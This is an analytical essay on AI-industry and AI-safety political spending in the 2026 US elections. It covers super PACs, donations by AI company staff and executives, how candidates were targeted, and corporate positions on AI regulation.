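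Warren Gunnels, a senior aide to Senator Bernie Sanders, wants to ban super PACs, Common Dreams reported in *'F\*ck the Consultants'*. He was attacking the AI industry's political spending, but a ban would also shut down Guardrails Alliance's super PAC and Dream NYC.

The usual defence of this funding is that somebody has to counter the industry's spending. Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that if attack ads could beat him, politicians everywhere would avoid the subject of AI regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, the cryptocurrency investor, told Curi that he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions. Their fear was reasonable. In September 2026 Politico reported that Democratic consultants were privately advising candidates in close races not to talk about AI regulation, in case the industry spent heavily against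 them.

The groups that responded to the industry have used threats too. In October Guardrails Action, apparently a sister organisation of Guardrails Alliance, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Guardrails can reply that it was pushing candidates towards what most voters wanted. That's a good defence for 2026, but it would fail if staff and voters came to want different things.

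Both sides have already spent money supporting the people who will write Democratic policy. The Lever, an investigative news site, found that a five-member commission on AI set up by the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was full of members who had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors (Common Dreams). A Public First super PAC supported one member, Valerie Foushee, in her primary. Leading the Future supported another, Josh Gottheimer, and Public First Action praised him in its advertising.

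Staff at AI companies give much less to politics than executives do. According to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Common Dreams, AI executives who met President Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and related projects. Recorded AI donations from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come to about a fortieth of that. The concern about wealthy insiders buying influence therefore applies more to executives than to staff.

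### How much does the donors' agreement prove?

Members of the effective altruism movement try to put their money and careers where they will do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI is among the greatest dangers people face, and some joined AI companies for that reason. Transformer suggested that the movement partly explains why staff give so much. It found that Anthropic's engineers had given to the same candidates as employees of three organizations linked to the movement: the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's own main donor.

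If 100 strangers examined AI models separately and all became alarmed, that would be strong evidence of danger. Alarm among 100 donors who read the same forums and recommend candidates to each other is weaker evidence, because they may share the same mistake. If the donors' errors have a fairly modest correlation of 0.2, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of five independent people, since 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) is 4.8. The 0.2 is a guess, but the result shows that even a modest correlation can make a large group's opinion much less reliable.

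Another problem is that a donation may reflect views an employee held before she was hired. If she joined Anthropic because she already feared AI, her donation is evidence about who chooses to work there, but it adds little to the case that insiders have seen something the public hasn't.

None of this means the donors are wrong. Their shared concern may have led them to study the risks earlier and more carefully than other people did. Support for regulation also extends well beyond the movement, since teachers' and professors' unions help fund Guardrails and most voters want stricter rules. According to Curi, Trump's allies have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates tied to effective altruism. Criticizing people's associations is easier than answering their arguments about audits. The best insider evidence is specific enough for others to check, like the warning about monitoring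 at OpenAI, whatever the insider's philosophy.

### The targets Guardrails Alliance chose

*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Guardrails Alliance would spend $1.2 million against the Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez, three House candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Some Democrats warned that attacking fellow Democrats could help elect opponents of regulation.

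The results didn't bear out that fear. Feely lost by 53% to 46%, according to KJZZ's *Democrat Amish Shah wins Arizona's 1st Congressional District seat over Jay Feely* (2026). Flint was nine points behind when his opponent declared victory, according to Flathead Beacon's *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana's Western U.S. House Race* (2026). Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was also a Democrat, so no Republican could have taken the seat.

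But Guardrails deserves little credit for beating Gomez. In August the House ethics committee announced that it was reviewing allegations of sexual misconduct against him, which he denied, and he trailed by 59% to 41% the day after the election (FOX LA's *California House District 34* (2026)). Gonzales-Torres also attacked him over the inquiry and his support for Israel. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising about AI is unlikely to have caused an 18-point defeat, and politicians who think it did will overestimate the group's power.

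A more serious problem with the strategy is that Guardrails picked targets based on whom Leading the Future supported. A candidate can't stop a super PAC from advertising on his behalf. He can only disavow it, as a letter published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) urged Gomez and four other Democrats to do in April. Leading the Future's support is also a poor guide to how someone will vote, since Ben McAdams in Utah and Byron Donalds in Florida both took positions its funders dislike. If Guardrails keeps choosing targets this way, Leading the Future could get it to attack a Democrat friendly to Guardrails by praising him.

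Leading the Future told Curi that anyone serious about AI safety should be building a broad coalition, because a law needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but Democrats will be four votes short of 60. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails, thinks Democrats should instead take a bold stand because Republican leaders are on the wrong side of public opinion. Her approach helps win elections, but it could make those four votes harder to find.

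### When a company changes its mind

Policymakers understandably complain about AI companies' reversals. OpenAI objected to SB 1047 in 2024 and praised state laws in 2026, so an aide who heard both can't easily predict what it will say about the next bill. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which gives officials another reason to wonder how firm a company's position is.

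A company that never changed its mind as its models improved would be worse, though. The reasonable complaint is that companies change positions without explaining why. OpenAI gave a reason for its September 2026 endorsements, but it never explained why it had dropped the first Illinois bill, and it later counted SB 53 among the laws it had supported. A dated public list of each company's positions on bills, with the reasons for any change, would solve much of the problem and cost almost nothing.

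### What boards can do about executives' gifts

Bruce Freed heads the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group that wants more oversight of corporate political spending. He told Fearn that donations by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company" and that boards should weigh the damage to its reputation when the giving overlaps with its business or the rules it faces. OpenAI is a clear example of this risk. It published its statement distancing itself from Leading the Future almost nine months after the Brockmans gave their $25 million. By then, congressional offices had long treated the group's views as OpenAI's.

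Boards have limited power to act on Freed's advice, at least in California. The state bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' politics, and this protects managers too, so a board that told its president to stop donating or leave could be breaking the law. Directors can still ask executives to tell them about large gifts in advance, point out the likely harm, and publish the company's own position before others define it in their advertising.

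The advice applies equally to Anthropic, where Amodei and his co-founder Tom Brown have also made large personal gifts. It is less clear what a board should do about Lofgren, who holds no executive post but gave as much as Amodei.
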